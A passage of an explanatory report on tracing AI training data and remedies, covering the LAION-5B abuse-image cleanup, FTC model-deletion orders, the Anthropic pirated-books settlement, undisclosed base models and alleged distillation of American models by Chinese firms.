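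The EU's duties for high-risk systems apply to hiring tools from December 2027, which gives researchers a chance to test whether documentation reduces bias. They could send matched CVs through tools sold in Europe and tools sold only elsewhere, before and after that date. But the same law also requires vendors to look for bias in their data, so a smaller gap between groups could come from that work rather than from anyone reading the documentation.

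Random assignment would avoid this problem. A large buyer, such as a government that uses dozens of hiring tools, could require a randomly chosen half of its vendors to publish a datasheet and the scoring instructions for their labels. A year later, it would run the same bias test on every tool, without telling the vendors in advance which groups the test would compare.

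## Cases in which records led to a remedy, or their absence prevented one

Individual cases can show in detail how a record reached someone with the power to act on it and what then happened to the models. Unlike a randomised trial, they can't measure the average effect of disclosure.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* gives a total of 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. Thiel could examine the dataset without LAION's permission because anyone could download it. On the day of the report, LAION (2023) pointed out that the dataset consists of captions and links to pictures elsewhere on the web.

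LAION withdrew the dataset that day and asked everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. If so, the links stayed in circulation longer than necessary.

The cleaning relied on a record that LAION had made for another purpose. In early 2023, after a study warned that attackers could swap the images behind the links, LAION had computed a hash of every image in the dataset. For the cleaning, British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images, and Thiel another 3,114. LAION compared these with its own hashes, found 2,236 matches and removed them without opening any images. Without its earlier hashes, it would have had to download billions of images again, including the illegal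 ones, and many of the links no longer worked.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because some of the matched links were probably dead. But the count covers only exact copies of images the organisations already knew about, so cropped or resized versions may remain.

In August 2024, LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Anyone who still had the old version could compare the two and delete the entries missing from the new one. The comparison can't be used to identify which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries.

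It had no such method for models. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on the old dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce abuse images. That week, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face and said it was retiring a model it no longer maintained. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

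### Orders to delete models as well as data

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can go further than LAION could. Since 2019, some of its settlements have required companies to delete models along with the data they shouldn't have used. Deleting only the data would leave the company with most of the benefit, because the model keeps what it learned. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a law firm's review, traces the first such order to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data.

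The 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, shows what investigators have to find out. According to the FTC, the company took millions of faces from users' photographs between 2017 and 2019 and combined them with public images to make four datasets. It used the technology developed from one of these datasets in the app and in face recognition services it sold to businesses. It had also kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

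The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photographs, the facial measurements of users who hadn't given express consent, and any model developed with users' pictures. It had 90 days to delete the models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had done so. Mintz treats this report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the report is the company's own statement.

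The order covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data, so even a small contribution counted. To comply, a company has to know which models were trained on which data. Suppose the hiring vendor has made five models and learns that one former client had no right to share its applications. If the training log lists each client's data separately, the vendor may find that only three models used those applications. If the log records them only as "applications", the vendor must delete all five models or guess, and the regulator can't easily tell whether it guessed correctly.

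The wording also leaves it unclear whether distilled models are covered. If the vendor had distilled a sixth model from one of the three before deleting it, the sixth would not have trained on the client's applications, though it might have learned from them indirectly. A regulator could argue that the data had still contributed to the sixth model, but would first need the model lineage to discover that the model existed.

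Mintz lists further orders against the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, the education platform Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid case, from December 2023, is the most relevant to bias. The FTC alleged that the company's face recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters and that Rite Aid failed to prevent inaccurate and discriminatory results. Some of these customers were watched, banned from stores or reported to the police. The proposed settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived from them. The case was the FTC's first use of its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

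In the latest case, twelve years passed between the data transfer and the deletion. In 2014, the founder of the face recognition company Clarifai asked the dating site OkCupid for "a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that OkCupid handed over nearly three million photographs, with location and demographic data, without a formal agreement or notice to users. The FTC began investigating after a *New York Times* article in 2019 and announced a settlement with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026.

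The settlement barred the two companies from misrepresenting their data practices, but imposed no fine and didn't require deletion. The FTC didn't accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. It didn't say how long those models had been in use. After so many years, they may have had little commercial value. It is also unknown whether any models derived from them survive elsewhere.

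Deletion orders may become rarer. On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletion remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

### How lawyers listed 482,460 pirated books

The largest remedy so far came from a private lawsuit. In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic over its use of Books3, a collection of pirated books inside the Pile, an open dataset that Anthropic had acknowledged using. The *Order on Class Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) states that an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021.

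Court-ordered discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, then uncovered a much larger collection. The authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, write in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) that Anthropic resisted their requests but eventually revealed two more sources, the pirate libraries Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). According to the court's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic had downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi. Together these were about 36 times as many as in Books3.

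In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought and scanned, but he did not extend that protection to the pirated copies in its library. In July he allowed the authors suing Anthropic to represent everyone whose books it had got from LibGen or PiLiMi, whether or not it had used the books for training. Because the claims depended on where the files came from, the authors didn't have to prove what any model had learned from them.

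They did have to establish which books were involved and who owned them. The list took four steps:

1. Anthropic had downloaded a catalogue with each library, with fields such as title, author and ISBN, the number that identifies a book. The authors' lawyers used this metadata to identify the books.
2. Their experts matched the catalogues with other sources, including copyright registrations.
3. They kept works that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and whose owners had registered them in the United States in time. The registration had to fall within five years of publication, and also either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.
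4. Anthropic reviewed a draft and had the chance to add works.

The final list had 482,460 works, about 7% of the seven million copies. Many of the others were presumably duplicates or books without a timely American registration. The lawyers argue that the list must be fairly complete because the $1.5 billion covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more for free and been released from claims over them. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if Anthropic had looked for omissions. Writers whose books are missing from the list can still sue separately.

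Books3 had no comparable catalogue. Alsup refused to let the authors represent the copyright owners of its books because identifying titles and authors "would be too problematic", according to MLex's *US judge certifies 'pirated books' class of copyright owners suing Anthropic* (2025). Someone whose book appeared only in Books3 therefore received nothing from the $1.5 billion settlement, even though Books3 had been public from the start. The settlement covered the two sources that Anthropic had kept quiet about.

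The pirate libraries' detailed catalogues made it possible to bring one large claim against Anthropic. A developer that discarded titles and authors would be harder to sue in this way, which gives developers an incentive to discard that information. A duty to keep provenance records would remove that advantage if breaking the duty cost more than the lawsuit.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, gave final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the listed works, or 91%. In Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan calculates that about $3,127 will remain for each claimed work after costs. Authors often have to share this equally with their publishers. By early September, two law firms' groups had appealed over fees, and a class member had appealed over the exclusion of unregistered books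 and the size of the payments. These appeals could delay payment.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them, but not to delete or retrain any model. Anthropic stated in the agreement that none of its commercially released language models had trained on any part of LibGen or PiLiMi. Associated Press (2026) nonetheless described the payment as compensation for using pirated books to train Claude. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover Books3 or unreleased models.

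### What discovery can reach

The European public summary and discovery in the books case differ in almost every respect.

| | European public summary | Discovery in the books case |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | The AI Office, through a template | The authors' lawyers, with disputes going to the judge |
| What it produces | A short form | More than 80,000 documents, 20 depositions, and a procedure for inspecting training data and source code |
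| Who can see the result | Anyone | Mainly the two sides, under a protective order |
| Who can start it | The law requires it from every provider | Someone with a legal claim and the money or lawyers to pursue it |

Shen and colleagues doubt that an inspector can find undisclosed data without knowing what to look for. The lawyers in this case didn't know about the two libraries, but they could question the people who had downloaded the files and demand the company's internal messages. They also subpoenaed evidence from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, the creator of Books3 and the people behind PiLiMi.

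The case succeeded, but it was expensive. The two sides fought over 17 discovery motions, and the court awarded the authors' lawyers about $101.6 million in fees for the whole case. The settlement ended the investigation days before the deadline for gathering evidence, so no jury tested Anthropic's account of which models had used the books. The public can't check that account, though the lawyers may have been able to.

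Voluntary disclosure still contributed to the outcome. If Anthropic had not acknowledged using the Pile, the authors would have had much less to base their first complaint on. Plaintiffs can use discovery to expand on a known fact, but a court usually won't order it on a mere suspicion that a company's data includes something illegal.

### Products built on another team's model

Users have usually started the disputes over undisclosed base models. In May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that interprets images, and presented it as their own cheap alternative to OpenAI's model. Users noticed that its code and structure closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

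The most convincing evidence was that both models could read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo strips and made the same mistakes. The Chinese team had scanned and labelled these characters itself and had never published the data, so a separately trained model was very unlikely to have learned them. The characters thus served as an unintended marker. Two of the three developers apologised, and their team took the model down.

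In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A user found a reference to Kimi in the model's internal identifier, and Cursor then confirmed the connection and called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said the use was authorised. The remedy was a corrected public account, and Cursor's customers could keep using the model. If Cursor had changed the identifier, outsiders would have had to rely on lineage tests to find the connection.

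Comparing two models' weights can fail to settle whether one was derived from the other. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a strong statistical similarity between the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied building its model by further training another company's model. Huawei's training log and saved checkpoints could have supported or refuted the accusation far better than a comparison of finished weights, but HonestAGI had no power to demand them.

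### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies' advisory alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, in millions of exchanges. The advisory also lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies call distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government is likely aware of it.

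China rejected the accusation the next day (Associated Press, 2026). Its Ministry of Commerce had already answered a similar charge about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second is not evidence for the first. Distillation is an ordinary research technique, and the American complaint is about doing it secretly, on a huge scale and against the model owners' terms.

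A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai instead questions the American government's motives. It argues that the government is using the accusations to bring a domestic policy agenda into diplomacy and to prepare for sanctions on models and algorithms. The centre may be right about the motives, but the accusations could still be accurate.

DeepSeek had given its own account a year before the advisory. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, it said the pre-training data for the underlying base model came from web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't included such answers deliberately, which would make the distillation accidental. The statement doesn't cover the later models or the other five companies.

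Proving that a company trained its model on the answers of a competitor's model would require records from both companies. The American developers have logs of who sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked about. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the attribution is correct, such logs are strong evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers. The logs can't show which answers were used to train which model, or how much the answers improved it. The records that would show this are in China, where American investigators can't demand them.

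The public evidence for extraction is therefore stronger than that for its effect. Researchers could measure the effect by training the same model with and without the disputed answers, but they would need the companies' training data.

The response has mostly been warnings. In April, the State Department told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft* (2026). The September advisory urged American developers to protect their models. Developers can close suspicious accounts, which limits further extraction but doesn't affect models already trained. Several of the accused companies publish their weights, so even a successful order against one couldn't recall the copies people have downloaded.

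### The cases that are missing

The successful investigations depended on either open access or the legal power to compel disclosure. Thiel could download LAION-5B, and anyone could compare Llama3-V with the model it copied. The FTC and the authors' lawyers could demand documents that Everalbum and Anthropic would otherwise have kept private. HonestAGI did not have Huawei's records and could not compel their release, and its accusation remained a dispute over statistics.

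Remedies affect the trained model less often than they affect the data. Everalbum and Clarifai reported deleting models, and the Llama3-V team withdrew theirs. The $1.5 billion settlement removed files and LAION's repair changed a dataset, but neither changed the products people were using unless another company chose to act.

These examples can't show how often tracing succeeds, because a complete failure seldom leaves a case to describe. Books3 is an exception, because the judge who refused to include it in the class action explained in writing which records were missing. More often, an investigation stops before anyone files a complaint, as it would have for the 29 systems linked to incidents whose underlying model the Open Data Institute couldn't identify.

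The selection also favours harms that are easier to detect. Copyright owners can recognise their own books in a list, and a photograph can match a known hash. Only the Rite Aid case was mainly about unfair treatment, and the people affected knew that staff had stopped them or told them to leave. A job applicant who is unfairly rejected has no comparable sign that something went wrong, so her case is unlikely to appear in a collection like this one.
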